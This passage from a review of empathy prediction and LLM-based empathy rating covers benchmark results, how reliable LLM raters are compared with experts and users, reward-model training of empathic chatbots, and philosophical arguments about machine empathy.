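| Component | Median r without it | Median r with it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty | .556 | .586 |
| Alignment loss | .556 | .552 |
| Four passes instead of one | .585 | .611 |
| Data augmentation | .423 | .607 |

By far the largest gain came from data augmentation, which has nothing to do with uncertainty. The alignment loss did nothing by itself.

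To test the predicted uncertainty, the researchers corrupted some ratings on purpose, and it did distinguish corrupted examples from clean ones. This shows that UPLME can find ratings that don't fit their text, but it can't determine why they don't fit. It can't distinguish an essay by someone who was deeply moved but wrote drily from one whose writer clicked the wrong end of the scale, and both should get a large variance.

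UPLME's higher scores also don't show that the ratings were noisy, because the method, though built for noisy labels, helped about as much on labels not known to be noisy. On the news essays, it raised the median correlation from .554 for plain RoBERTa to .623, a gain of .069. On the pairs of personal stories, which two outside annotators had rated and where the researchers claim no noise problem, it raised the median from .18 to .256, a gain of .076.

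### Are the gains larger than chance?

UPLME and relabelling both beat the best published correlations for self-reported empathy.

| Method | Test essays | Earlier best | New best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPLME | 525 (2022) | .558 | .580 | not reported |
| UPLME | 83 (2024) | .629 | .634 | .623 |
| Relabelling | 83 (2024) | .629 | .648 | .548 |

The 95% intervals for the new scores, in table order, are roughly .52 to .63, .48 to .75 and .50 to .76, and all of them contain the old record. This test is a little too strict, because models tested on the same essays share much of their sampling error. If the two models' predictions correlate at .85, which is a guess, a lead would have to be about .04 on 525 essays and .09 on 83 to be significant, and all three leads are smaller than that.

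Scores also vary by chance between training runs. The .648 is the best of five runs with the same data and the same threshold of 4.5, and the median of those runs was .548, well below the old record. Hasan and colleagues say they report best runs because earlier papers did. UPLME's median on the 83 essays, .623, is also slightly below the record it is claimed to beat. When the relabelling team rebuilt the organisers' 2024 baseline from its published description, their best run reached .607 instead of .629, so unreported training details can change a score by as much as most claimed advances do.

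Comparing medians within a single paper is fairer, and gives improvements of around .05 to .07. These are probably real for these 83 essays, and Hasan and colleagues report very small p-values for theirs. But those tests appear to compare training runs, and repeated runs on the same essays can't show that a gain would carry over to new ones. The researchers also compared thresholds on the test essays, which favours whichever threshold happened to suit those essays.

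The relabelling paper reports a typical error of .092 points on the seven-point scale for its best run, which is implausibly low given a correlation of .648. That correlation leaves 58% of the variance in the ratings unexplained, so the error must be at least three quarters of the ratings' standard deviation. The median run's error of 1.35 is far more believable. Hasan and colleagues also found that 44 of the 100 essays in the 2023 test set reappear in the 2024 validation set. To show how this overlap can inflate scores, they trained a model on the 2024 training and validation data. It scored .576 on the 2023 test set, above the previous best of .563, with the help of essays it had already seen.

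In March 2026, Hasan, Yao and colleagues published a version under the same title in a signal-processing journal. It still gives .648 as the state of the art.

### What a reliable questionnaire can hide

The empathy scale's split-half reliability would allow a correlation of about .94, so inconsistent answers to its six adjectives can't explain why models stall near .6.

But consistent answers can still be wrong. The war essay's average of exactly 1.0 is possible only if its writer chose 1 for all six adjectives, and the mining essay's 7.0 needs six 7s. However those answers are split in half, the two halves agree perfectly. So the two ratings that Hasan and colleagues offer as their clearest examples of noise would raise the split-half figure. A participant who misreads the direction of the scale, or clicks down one column to finish sooner, appears reliable on this measure.

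Suppose a model could reach a correlation of .9 if every writer answered carefully. If some writers gave ratings unrelated to their essays, but with the same average and spread as everyone else's, the correlation would fall in proportion to their share. A third of all writers would have to do this to bring .9 down to .6, and a tenth would lower it only to .81. Buechel and colleagues removed about 8% of their participants for ignoring the instructions. Some careless raters who wrote acceptable essays must have slipped through, but a third seems like a lot.

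A few reverse-worded items, such as "unmoved", would expose participants who give every item the same rating. Asking participants to rate the same article again a week later would be less informative, since their feelings may have changed by then.

### Giving the model more than the essay

If the essays lack information, a model given other information about the writer should do better. Age, income and personality scores added little in the shared tasks. For *EmpathicStories++*, Shen, Kim and colleagues (2024) collected people's own experiences, which are closer to the source of the feeling.

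Researchers put small social robots running on ChatGPT in people's homes for a month, and 41 participants completed 269 sessions. In each session, the participant told the robot a personal story. The robot replied and picked three stories by other people that it predicted the participant would empathise with. The participant rated their empathy with each story on a slider from 1 to 5, then talked about how they related to the narrator. The researchers recorded video, sound and transcripts, 53 hours in all.

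This gives two prediction tasks. In one, the model predicts the rating from the participant's own story and the story they read. In the other, it predicts the rating from what the participant said about the story afterwards. GPT-4 did both from the transcript without training on these data. The researchers did train AMER, a smaller network for emotion in video, on them.

| Model | Input | r from own story | r from later reflection |
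|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | words | .232 | .508 |
| AMER | words | .055 | .054 |
| AMER | words and voice | .068 | .373 |
| AMER | words and video | .040 | .400 |
| AMER | words, voice and video | .105 | .367 |

A person's own story is a weak predictor of how they will react to someone else's. The study probably underestimates the connection, though, because the robot chose stories that resembled the participant's instead of picking them at random.

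Adding either voice or video raised AMER's correlation on the reflections from .05 to nearly .4. GPT-4 did better than that from the words alone, so the words held information that AMER couldn't extract, and AMER's gain may overstate how much voice and video matter. The table leaves out the highest published correlation, .560, which a simpler recurrent network got from words and video. The same network got .031 from words alone and .068 from words, voice and video together, and its accuracy was nearly the same in all three cases. The .560 is more likely a misplaced decimal point than a real improvement.

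When Shen and colleagues divided the ratings into high and low, GPT-4 was right on 73.7% of reflections, while always guessing the more common answer would apparently have been right on 75%. The researchers cut the recordings into more than 180,000 overlapping eight-second clips, but the dataset has only about 800 ratings, from 269 sessions with three stories each.

Work on speech with outside labels is more advanced. Chen (2026), in *Modeling Empathy and Human Conversation Dynamics*, built a corpus of spoken English with segments marked as empathetic or neutral, and argues that text-only models miss too much. Chen also compared models using one source, such as sound, with a model that combined text, sound and video. The cases where they disagreed lay near the boundary between empathetic and neutral and differed from the clear ones in pitch and loudness, which suggests that they are ambiguous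 and not simply mislabelled. But annotators who hear a warm voice will rate it as warm, so a speech model has an advantage in predicting their labels. AMER's results leave open whether a voice also reveals what the speaker felt.

The robot study bears on the noise explanation because its participants were not anonymous crowd workers hurrying through five articles, and they answered with one slider instead of a list of adjectives. Yet the best credible correlation between what people said about a story and how they rated their own empathy was about .5, similar to the correlation for the news essays. If careless crowd work were the main obstacle, we would expect a higher correlation. This suggests that people leave a good part of what they feel out of what they say, but the evidence is modest because a single slider is also noisy and nobody measured how much.

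## Large language models as raters of empathy, 2025 and 2026

Unlike the fine-tuned Llama entries in the shared tasks, LLM raters such as the ones Hasan and colleagues used on the news-story essays learn a scale only from their instructions and sometimes a few examples. Researchers can therefore switch to a new rating scheme by rewriting the prompt.

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) examined in detail how reliable large language models' ratings of empathy are. They used 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which one party describes a problem and the other offers support. Each dataset has its own questions for raters, with 21 questions across the four.

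| Scheme | Conversations | Questions | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | short chats between crowd workers about an upsetting event | 3, on empathy, relevance and fluency | 1 to 5 |
| EPITOME | a Reddit post and one reply | 3, one for each mechanism | 0 to 2 |
| Perceived Empathy | a personal story and one written reply | 9, such as whether the reply would make the person feel understood | 1 to 7 |
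| Lend an Ear | four-minute chats in which a person comforts a chatbot with a work problem | 6, three on helpful and three on unhelpful behaviour | 1 to 5 |

In the Perceived Empathy scheme, outside raters guess how the person with the problem would feel, so despite its name the scheme measures observed empathy.

Three communication researchers, all co-authors of the paper, independently answered every question. Most of the crowd ratings came with the datasets. The LLM raters were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the main results use Gemini.

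The prompt first tells the model that it is an expert in empathic communication. It then gives several pages of guidance, such as to ask open questions, acknowledge a feeling before offering solutions, and get permission before giving advice, along with examples of good and bad replies. After that, it provides three conversations from the same dataset with their expert scores, the new conversation, and the question with its scale. The model must answer with only a number.

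### What experts and models agree on

Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa. The table shows nine of the 21 questions and the median over all of them.

| Question | Between experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | .77 | .74 | .34 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | .76 | .76 | .51 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | .69 | .86 | .43 |
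| Advice giving (Lend an Ear) | .69 | .66 | .33 |
| Understood (Perceived Empathy) | .60 | .53 | .20 |
| Empathy (Empathetic Dialogues) | .53 | .35 | .15 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | .49 | .17 | .12 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | .43 | .59 | .14 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | .29 | .59 | .37 |
| Median of all 21 | .58 | .60 | .33 |

The researchers set the threshold for high agreement at .58, the experts' median. Gemini reached it on 15 of the 21 questions and the crowd on one. Gemini also tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with one another (a correlation of .67 across the 21 questions). For the crowd, that correlation was only .17.

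Experts agreed most on things they could point to in the text, such as whether a reply contains a question or advice. They agreed much less on whether a reply communicates an understanding of the other person, because the rater has to guess what the writer meant and how it would come across. The clearest case is EPITOME's interpretations, where two of the three experts agreed at .62 but the third agreed with neither of them above .29, so one expert probably read the question differently. EPITOME's original crowd workers had averaged .69 across the three mechanisms after training and feedback, which the experts here did not get. The training may have taught those workers a shared convention that isn't in the question.

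The crowd workers and the experts often drew opposite conclusions from the same words. In one chat the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts called this dismissive because it turns the person's trouble into something everybody has. Only one crowd worker marked it as dismissing emotions, while one marked it as validating emotions, another as encouraging elaboration, and another as demonstrating understanding. The crowd's average ratings were higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay raters give credit for good intentions.

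However, part of the models' lead over the crowd could come from better instructions. Unlike the crowd, the models had guidance in the prompt from the same research tradition as the experts, and three scored examples that showed how experts use each scale.

### Why there is no answer key

Studies of LLM raters often treat the experts' median rating as the truth and report the model's F1 against it. Kumar and colleagues object that this hides too much. If an expert rates four replies 2, 3, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale and the model rates them 3, 4, 6 and 7, the model's F1 is 0 because none of its ratings match the expert's. But its weighted kappa is .83, because it puts the replies in the same order and rates each only one point higher.

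F1 also depends on the number of categories. Individual experts scored an average F1 of 63.9 against the experts' median on EPITOME, which has three levels, and 32.0 on Perceived Empathy, which has seven, although they agreed better on Perceived Empathy by weighted kappa. Reducing a seven-point scale to "high" and "low" makes F1 depend on the cutoff. For the question of whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, the F1 between one expert and the crowd ranged from 45 to 94.7 across cutoffs.

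A more basic reason is that when three experts disagree about an interpretation, a model can't be right or wrong about it in any simple sense. Expert agreement shows how much consistency a question allows, so a model's low score may mean only that the question is vague.

### Is the model as good as an expert?

The medians of .60 and .58 suggest that the model did slightly better than an expert, but they are not quite comparable. The .58 is the agreement between two individual experts, whereas the .60 is the agreement between the model and the median of all three, and a median of three ratings is steadier than any single one. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, and the median like an average, the expected agreement between a new expert and the combined rating of k others is

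$$r_{\text{new},k}=\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\,r}}=\frac{.58\times 1.73}{\sqrt{2.16}}\approx .68$$

A fourth expert of the same quality would therefore have reached about .68. The model's .60 corresponds to agreement of about .51 with a single expert, compared with .58 between two experts. The paper's supplement is consistent with this estimate. Its figures for agreement with the experts under the same style of prompt give medians of .53 for Gemini, .52 for Claude and .40 for GPT-4o. Gemini's figure is lower there than in the main table, perhaps because the supplement compares it with one expert at a time.

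Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), which announced the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes the models as performing "almost as well as human experts", which seems about right.

The count of 15 out of 21 is less certain. With 50 conversations per scheme, a kappa of .60 is compatible with a true value from about .4 to .75, so several questions could easily have fallen on the other side of the threshold. Many of the questions also overlap. For eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy, the experts' answers to the other questions predicted over 90% of the variation in their ratings, so the model's seven passes on that scheme are not independent.

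The worst result, on dismissing emotions, deserves more attention than the median because anyone using an LLM rater to monitor a support service would presumably want it to catch this behaviour. Gemini's agreement with the experts was .17, and in the supplement all three models were between .11 and .14. Asking the models to reason step by step did not improve agreement.

For six of the Perceived Empathy questions, the people who had told the stories also rated the replies, which is perceived empathy in the strict sense. Their ratings agreed with the crowd's at .33 and with the experts' at only .11. Kumar and colleagues warn that the agreement with the crowd may be superficial, because both groups mostly used the top of the scale. But the low agreement with the experts is a problem for a method that aims to match experts, because a model that succeeds may tell us little about how the person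 who got the reply felt.

### When users rate the chatbot themselves

In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), employees of a large technology company used a chatbot for about four weeks whenever they wanted help with anything from writing an email to handling a family conflict. Each was assigned one of four chatbots, built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. After every conversation, they rated each of the chatbot's replies from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) on seven qualities, such as how well it understood their feelings, understood their goals, and remembered what they had told it. The 109 people who finished the study produced 695 conversations.

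Suh and colleagues then used GPT-4o to predict these ratings. The prompt defines the seven qualities, lists the five levels and includes the whole conversation. The model reasons step by step, then gives a brief explanation and a score, which can be a decimal. The paper's introduction mentions "adaptive-shot" prompting, which would mean choosing examples to suit each conversation, but the printed prompt contains no examples. The target was the average of a user's ratings over all seven qualities and all rated turns, for the 672 conversations that could be anonymised.

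| Measure | GPT-4o | Same guess every time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact level correct | .487 | .47 (always "very good") |
| Within one level | .960 | .970 (always "good") |
| Spearman correlation | .369 | 0 |

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's r calculated on ranks. It is the only one of the three measures on which the model clearly beats a constant guess, because users rated 604 of the 672 conversations good or very good. The correlation of .369 means that the model's ranking of the conversations agrees only modestly with the users' ranking.

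Suh and colleagues ran the whole test ten times, and the standard deviation of the correlation was only .015, so random variation in the model's answers was not the problem. The scores were stable for one model with one prompt, though a different prompt wording might have shifted them.

#### One poor turn

Users also rated each conversation overall at the end. If they had rated any reply poor or very poor on any quality, the overall rating was .657 points lower on average, after adjusting for the chatbot, the topic and the user's characteristics. The standardised difference between conversations with and without such a reply was large, at 1.14.

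A single bad reply may spoil a conversation, but users rated the replies after the conversation had ended, so a disappointing outcome could also have made them harsher about individual turns. Some of these conversations must also have been bad throughout.

Either way, GPT-4o had to predict an average rating, which hides such moments. If a user rates nine replies 5 and one reply 2, the average is 4.7, which rounds to "very good". The paper reports no test of GPT-4o against the users' overall ratings, which it might have matched better or worse.

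#### How much depended on the user

Suh and colleagues modelled the overall ratings using everything they had measured: the chatbot, the topic, whether there had been a poor turn, and the user's mood, age, trait empathy and attitudes to AI. These explained 29.4% of the variance. Allowing each user their own typical level raised this to 49.8%, so about a fifth of the variance came from lasting differences between people that a long questionnaire had missed. A rater that sees only the conversation has even less information.

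The users' comments show what made up some of the rest. One person marked a reply down for lacking the videos and examples they had hoped for but never requested. Another typed "simple steps to adopt", meaning leadership skills, and got advice about adopting a child. A third complained of too many suggestions and got an apology with three more, which they found superficial.

### Displayed and received empathy

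An expert-level result in one study and a modest correlation in the other can both be right, because the studies measure different things. Suppose Marta tells a chatbot that she can't stop thinking about the girl whose father died, and it replies with a kind sentence and five ways to take her mind off the news. Human raters can agree fairly well that the reply contains some warmth and a lot of unsolicited advice, and an LLM with the right rubric can agree with them. But whether Marta feels understood depends on whether she wanted advice, which she may not have mentioned in the conversation.

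The tests also differed in ways that favoured Kumar and colleagues' models. For three of the four datasets, they deliberately included conversations from the top and bottom quarters of the earlier crowd ratings, which spreads out the scores and makes agreement easier. Nearly all of Suh and colleagues' conversations scored at the top of the scale. Of these conversations, 44% were information tasks, where users may count a correct, well-aimed answer as the empathic one; one user said that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful".

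Perceived empathy seems to be a different kind of target, since even the experts in the first study reached only .11 agreement with the people who received the replies. But the gap between .60 and .369 doesn't measure how much harder perceived empathy is to predict.

*Reading between the lines*, a 2026 journal study, reports that language models match or exceed people at empathic accuracy, the ability to infer another person's emotions, and that the words alone can be enough. But people describing an experience usually say something about how it felt, while chatbot users rarely type what they think of the chatbot's manner.

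### Do people prefer what LLM raters score higher?

Even if an LLM rater can't tell how a particular recipient felt, its scores might reflect what people in general regard as good support. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues tested this in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026), a preregistered study, so they published the design and analysis plan before collecting the data.

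The conversations came from an experiment in which 968 people practised comforting a chatbot that played someone with a problem, such as a lost job or a dying parent. GPT-4o rated the human side on the six Lend an Ear behaviours. The overall score is the sum of the three helpful behaviours minus the sum of the three unhelpful ones, and ranges from −12 to 12. The researchers then picked 150 conversations across the whole range of quality and showed 150 new participants ten pairs each. For each pair, participants chose the conversation that would make someone with a problem feel more heard.

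| Gap in GPT-4o's score | Participants choosing the higher-scored conversation | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 51% | 51% |
| 5 points | 73% | 65% |
| 10 points | 93% | 79% |

GPT-4o's scores predicted the choice no better than chance when the gap was one point. They predicted it very well at ten points, although the fitted curve gives lower accuracy than the raw percentages. The curve is probably the better guide for gaps in between. Personal coaching by an AI raised participants' scores by about 2.9 points in the main experiment, which the researchers equate with winning about two thirds of such comparisons. A little under 60% seems more likely, since the curve reaches only 65% at five points.

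Kumar and colleagues also worked out a ranking from all 1,500 choices. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each conversation a strength s and assumes that i beats j with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

The resulting order correlated at .75 with GPT-4o's scores and at .85 with a ranking based on its choices between two conversations. Asking the model which of two conversations is better may therefore work better than asking it for scores.

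Lay people and a model agree much more closely here than in the 2025 paper, where the crowd and Gemini often barely agreed. Choosing between two conversations avoids differences in how people use rating scales. Each conversation also appeared in about 20 pairs, so individual quirks could cancel out.

The result supports using LLM raters to compare groups or spot large differences, but it provides little evidence that they can distinguish between single conversations of similar quality. The participants were also onlookers judging support given to a chatbot, so nobody in the study had felt comforted or let down by the messages.

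The people who wrote the messages also rated themselves, and their ratings were almost unrelated to GPT-4o's. The two sets of ratings shared only 0.1% of their variance on how well the writers had empathised. While 87% of writers said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", GPT-4o gave that rating to 9%. Errors in GPT-4o's ratings may explain part of the gap, since its agreement with experts on demonstrating understanding was only .39 in the earlier supplement. But noise in its overall score can't explain all of it, because that score did line up with the onlookers' choices. Omitaomu and colleagues also found no significant correlation between observed and self-reported empathy in 2022, with far fewer people.

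### High marks for AI-written support

A language model used as a rater might give higher scores to text written by language models. In the same 2026 paper, Kumar and colleagues had four models play the supporter in 100 conversations each, and GPT-4o scored these using the same method as for the human conversations.

| Model playing the supporter | Average score (maximum 12) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.58 |
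| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11.27 |
| GPT-4o | 8.57 |

People's first attempts, by contrast, ranged from −11 to 12, with a standard deviation of 4.1. GPT-4o did not favour its own writing, which got the lowest score of the four, mostly because it gave more advice. But the results can't rule out a preference for the polished style that newer models share. They could equally mean that these models name the feeling, ask an open question and hold back on advice, as the rubric rewards. People in blinded tests also tend to rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones, so a high score isn't by itself a sign of bias.

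The preference check still needs to include pairs with AI conversations. All 150 of its conversations had human supporters, so the agreement between GPT-4o and people may not extend to text by other models. The scale also can't rank the best systems, because nearly every reply scores close to perfect. The gap of .09 between the two Claude models is smaller than its margin of error.

LLM ratings of human writers may also be biased. GPT-4o scored women's first conversations about .2 standard deviations above men's, and scores fell slightly with age. Women also received somewhat higher ratings from their partners in *Empathic Conversations*, so the difference could be real, but Kumar and colleagues do not report whether human judges would see the same gap.

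None of these studies tested a 2026 model as the rater. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the newest rater, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from early 2025. Stronger models may well rate empathy as well as experts do, including in dismissive replies. But the text they rate would still not include a user's unstated hopes, such as wanting a video.

### Training a chatbot on an LLM rater's scores

If software can score empathy, developers can also train chatbots to raise the score. Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, did this with the SENSE-7 conversations. Before each conversation, users had said how much empathy they wanted, and they wanted far more when dealing with a distressing situation than when learning a skill. The researchers grouped the tasks into four clusters, and two of the researchers described suitable empathy for each cluster.

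The researchers had too few conversations, so they used GPT-4o to write opening messages and a small Llama model to write both sides of the rest. GPT-4o then rewrote the chatbot's replies in two versions, one that followed the intended pattern of empathy and one that went against it. The researchers used these to train an expert adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a language model, for each cluster. The system switches to the adapter that fits the user's task.

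To measure progress they used GPT-4o as a judge and also trained reward models, which read a conversation and output a score from 0 to 1. For a conversation that a user had rated r, with predicted score R, the training loss is

$$(R-r)^2-\ln\frac{e^{\beta R_+}}{e^{\beta R_+}+e^{\beta r}+e^{\beta R_-}}-\ln\frac{e^{\beta r}}{e^{\beta r}+e^{\beta R_-}}$$

R₊ and R₋ are the predicted scores for the empathic and unempathic rewrites, and β sets how sharply the loss penalizes a wrong order. The squared error keeps the model close to users' ratings. The other two terms push the model to score the empathic version above the original and the original above the unempathic one. With β at 5, an original rated .6 and rewrites scored .9 and .2, these two terms total about 0.35. If both rewrites also scored .6, the total would be 1.79.

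Shayegani and colleagues report that the adapters reduced the gap between desired and perceived empathy by 72.66% and raised scores by an average factor of 2.43. The adapters also kept the intended style over long conversations, whereas written instructions at the start, the method most developers rely on, quickly lost their effect.

But the 72.66% gain in "perceived" empathy was measured with the researchers' own metrics and reward models, not ratings from new users. The reward models were trained to favor patterns the researchers had written down, and the adapters were trained to produce them, so a large gain was likely whether or not users would notice it. When GPT-4o predicted what users of the original chatbots had felt, the correlation was .369. A chatbot could therefore improve greatly on such a measure without its users feeling better understood.

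## From predicting human empathy to claims about machine empathy, 2022 to 2026

A model that predicts empathy well doesn't necessarily understand people, comfort those who talk to it, or care about them. Readers may infer any of these from its accuracy, but each needs its own evidence.

### Four claims

| Claim about a model | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It predicts an empathy label | Its predictions match the ratings of a specified rater on new texts by new people |
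| It recognises what someone feels | Its account of a person's feelings matches that person's own account |
| It writes replies that people find empathic | People who receive its replies rate them well, ideally next to replies by humans |
| It feels or cares | Some agreement on what feeling or caring requires, and then signs that the model meets the requirement |

A model's ability to predict empathy labels implies little about whether it understands the text. The simplest model in Buechel and colleagues' 2018 study, a ridge regression, ignores word order, so it gives "The girl lost her father" and "Her father lost the girl" the same score even though a different person has died in each.

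If the model predicts 5.4 for Marta, who rated her own empathy 5.5, it has estimated how strongly she feels for the girl. It doesn't estimate what the girl feels, or whether Marta is mostly sad for the daughter or mostly moved by the father, and it can't write Marta a reply. Its prediction gives no reason to think it cares about Marta or the girl.

A high correlation seems to be some evidence that a model recognizes what a writer feels, because better models have to pick up more of it. The correlations reached so far are weak evidence, though, especially since simple vocabulary models come fairly close to complex ones. The 2026 study *Reading between the lines* tested whether language models can infer what people feel, and it supports the recognition claim much more directly than any score on an empathy label.

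A model can also write well-liked replies without recognising much of what a person feels. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) compared 3,265 replies by six language models with 1,290 replies by people, using a list of ten tactics such as paraphrasing and validating feelings. One sequence of tactics matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies, and 60% to 83% in a further sample. The people's replies varied more. A reply that restates the problem and calls the feeling understandable will suit most upset people, including some whose feelings it gets wrong.

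*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that developers should ask which capabilities a given system needs rather than what "true" empathy is. For example, a program that helps researchers sort forum posts needs only accurate labels, while one that keeps a grieving person company needs much more.

### A loose definition and its remedies

Lahnala and colleagues traced much of this confusion to how language researchers use the word. Their review found that most papers treat empathy as recognising an emotion and responding in a matching tone. Of the 48 papers they sorted, 19 evaluated empathy with a single rating of its emotional side, and only eight used several questions covering both its emotional and cognitive sides. Even researchers who defined empathy carefully often fell back on measuring emotion.

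Lahnala and colleagues reprint an exchange from a textbook on motivational interviewing that shows what systems that reward matching emotions miss. A patient recovering from a heart attack admits to being scared by chest pain during exercise, and the counsellor replies, "It reminds you of your heart attack." The counsellor has worked out what the pain means to the patient, without naming an emotion or mirroring the patient's tone. Such a system would probably score the reply low. Lahnala and colleagues also cite a 2021 finding that empathic listeners often respond to sadness or anger with a question.

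They propose several remedies, one of which is that researchers should say which reaction they are studying. The review distinguishes three that papers tend to treat as one. Sympathy is sorrow over someone's present situation. Tenderness is a warm feeling towards someone who seems vulnerable, and concerns their long-term needs. Compassion adds a wish to protect or help. A reader of the house-fire story could feel sympathy for the girl's loss this week and tenderness because she is a child who will grow up without a father. Batson's scale averages "sympathetic", "tender" and "compassionate" into one number, so this remedy would require splitting the label that most of the models in the shared tasks learned to predict.

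For cognitive empathy, they suggest modelling how a situation looks to the person in it. One theory lists six judgements a person makes about a situation, including how pleasant it is, who is responsible for it and how much control they have. They also recommend psychologists' test of empathic accuracy, in which a person records what they thought and felt, and researchers compare this with what an observer inferred. As far as they knew in 2022, nobody in language research had tried it. Finally, they want researchers to work less on emotional chatbots and more on tools for training people, such as simulated patients that let student doctors practise breaking bad news.

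The call for narrower terms has the most support, since narrow labels conflicted less than broad ones in *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*. The review recommends commonsense knowledge as a way to model perspective-taking, but this has less support so far because such knowledge barely improved emotion recognition in *COSMIC*. The empathic accuracy test best fits the recognition claim, but it requires people to disclose private feelings.

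Psychologists haven't settled the definition either, as Lahnala and colleagues acknowledge. Mark Davis, who created the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, complains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that "everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees." He and his co-authors warn of the "jingle fallacy", the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. When someone says AI provides empathy, Davis wants to know whether they mean understanding, compassion or something else.

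### Empathy as what users perceive

Suh and colleagues, who collected the SENSE-7 conversations, define a machine's empathy by its behaviour towards the user. They point out that psychologists mostly measure empathy by asking people about themselves, with statements such as "It upsets me to see someone being treated disrespectfully." Questioning a chatbot this way makes little sense. They also worry that talking about a system's inner states encourages people to credit it with human feelings.

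They therefore translate the usual parts of empathy into inputs and outputs. Affective empathy, which in a person involves sharing an emotion, becomes the user's perception that the chatbot has correctly identified their feelings, whether or not anything in the system resonates with those feelings. They break motivation down into visible behaviour, such as taking an interest and remembering what the user said earlier.

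*In praise of empathic AI* makes the practical case for this view. It comes from researchers who had disagreed about whether empathy is a good thing. They agree that expressions of empathy can make people feel validated and understood, and that it would be good for more people to have this. Supporters add that a chatbot doesn't tire and is available to people who have nobody else to ask.

It is hard to describe empathy consistently in terms of behaviour alone. Suh and colleagues set out to avoid judging a system's intentions, yet they describe one of their seven qualities, prosocial expression, as involving the agent's "desire to help and care for the user", which is an inner state. The inconsistency may be only a matter of wording, but it suggests that users who rate a reply as caring are guessing at the system's inner state.

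Defining empathy by perception also has the awkward consequence that a message can become less empathic without any change in its wording. This happens if a user rates a message 9 out of 10 and then lowers the rating to 8 after learning that a machine wrote it. Suh and colleagues could accept this, since they hold that empathy depends on context and on the user. But then a developer can't tell how empathic a chatbot is from its replies alone.

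### Empathy as feeling, motive or cost

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argue in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2021) that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". They write about medicine, where they define empathy as imagining what a moment feels like to a particular patient, guided by one's own emotions.

They list three benefits of this. Patients often drop emotional hints at first, and tell the rest of their story only when they sense the doctor is moved. Patients are more likely to follow treatment when they trust the doctor, and trust depends heavily on whether the doctor seems genuinely worried. Cancer patients who felt their doctor empathised with them while giving the diagnosis coped better afterwards. In each case, the patient is helped by sensing that somebody is paying attention and is concerned at that moment.

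Montemayor and colleagues grant that AI may become very good at cognitive empathy. This worries them because psychopathic patients are also good at reading emotions but feel none of the remorse that restrains other people. In their view, a machine lacks emotional resonance and any motive to help, and its attention isn't directed at the patient's good, so any help it gives is accidental.

An obvious objection is that this only repeats the old argument that machines can't have empathy because they have no inner experience. They reply that their own argument doesn't need that premise. The person who gives empathy doesn't need any special quality of experience, and may do better not to dwell on their own feelings. They do need to pay attention to the other person's emotions as they shift.

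This reply weakens the claim that empathic AI is impossible. If empathy consists largely of following someone's emotional shifts, experiments can partly settle how well a machine can do it. The word "accident" also seems too strong, because a chatbot trained on people's ratings of supportive replies doesn't produce such replies by luck, whatever else it lacks. The medical evidence concerns what patients perceived in human doctors, so it can't show whether patients would get the same benefits from a machine that seemed attentive.

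The ethical half of their argument is stronger. Patients with dementia may believe that a machine cares about them, and any comfort they get then rests on deception. Montemayor and colleagues doubt that patients who know they are talking to a machine would get the same benefits, but accept that this needs testing. They don't object to a "smart journal" that helps people reflect on their emotions, as long as nobody calls it empathy. They fear that, with health systems short of money, the label would lower what patients expect from human staff.

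*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a review of the medical literature, gives the opposite answer. Health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, so requiring AI to feel as well would hold it to a higher standard than doctors. This is a fair point about definitions, but it doesn't address the worry about what patients will come to expect.

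*AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (Perry, 2023) took a similar position. Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has since put more emphasis on the effort empathy takes. "Empathy is hard work," she told an audience at Brandeis University, according to The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026). People have limited energy, so when someone spends it on listening to you, you learn something about them. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) develops this into a theory. A colleague's unexpected kindness is a sign that they may be there for you next year. A chatbot's kind words take no effort and don't predict future support, so people value them less.

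Perry's account is easier to test than the argument from resonance because it doesn't require settling what machines feel. It implies that people will value expressions of concern less when they believe a machine wrote them, or when they suspect that a machine helped a human write them.

### AI replies against human replies

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 participants. They wrote ten short first-person accounts of an experience, five happy and five unhappy. For each account, participants read one reply by a person and one by GPT-4, rated both, and chose the better one. The compassion score, from 1 to 5, averages answers to three questions: whether the reply reflected the emotion in the account, whether it was compassionate, and whether it was impersonal (reverse-scored).

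For two of the experiments, ten crowd workers replied to each account, and the researchers kept the replies of the five workers a panel had ranked most compassionate. For the other two experiments, five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the replies.

| Experiment | Human writers | Participants | AI's lead, source hidden | AI's lead, source shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | selected crowd workers | 54 | .58 | not tested |
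| 2 | selected crowd workers | 197 | .65 | .27 |
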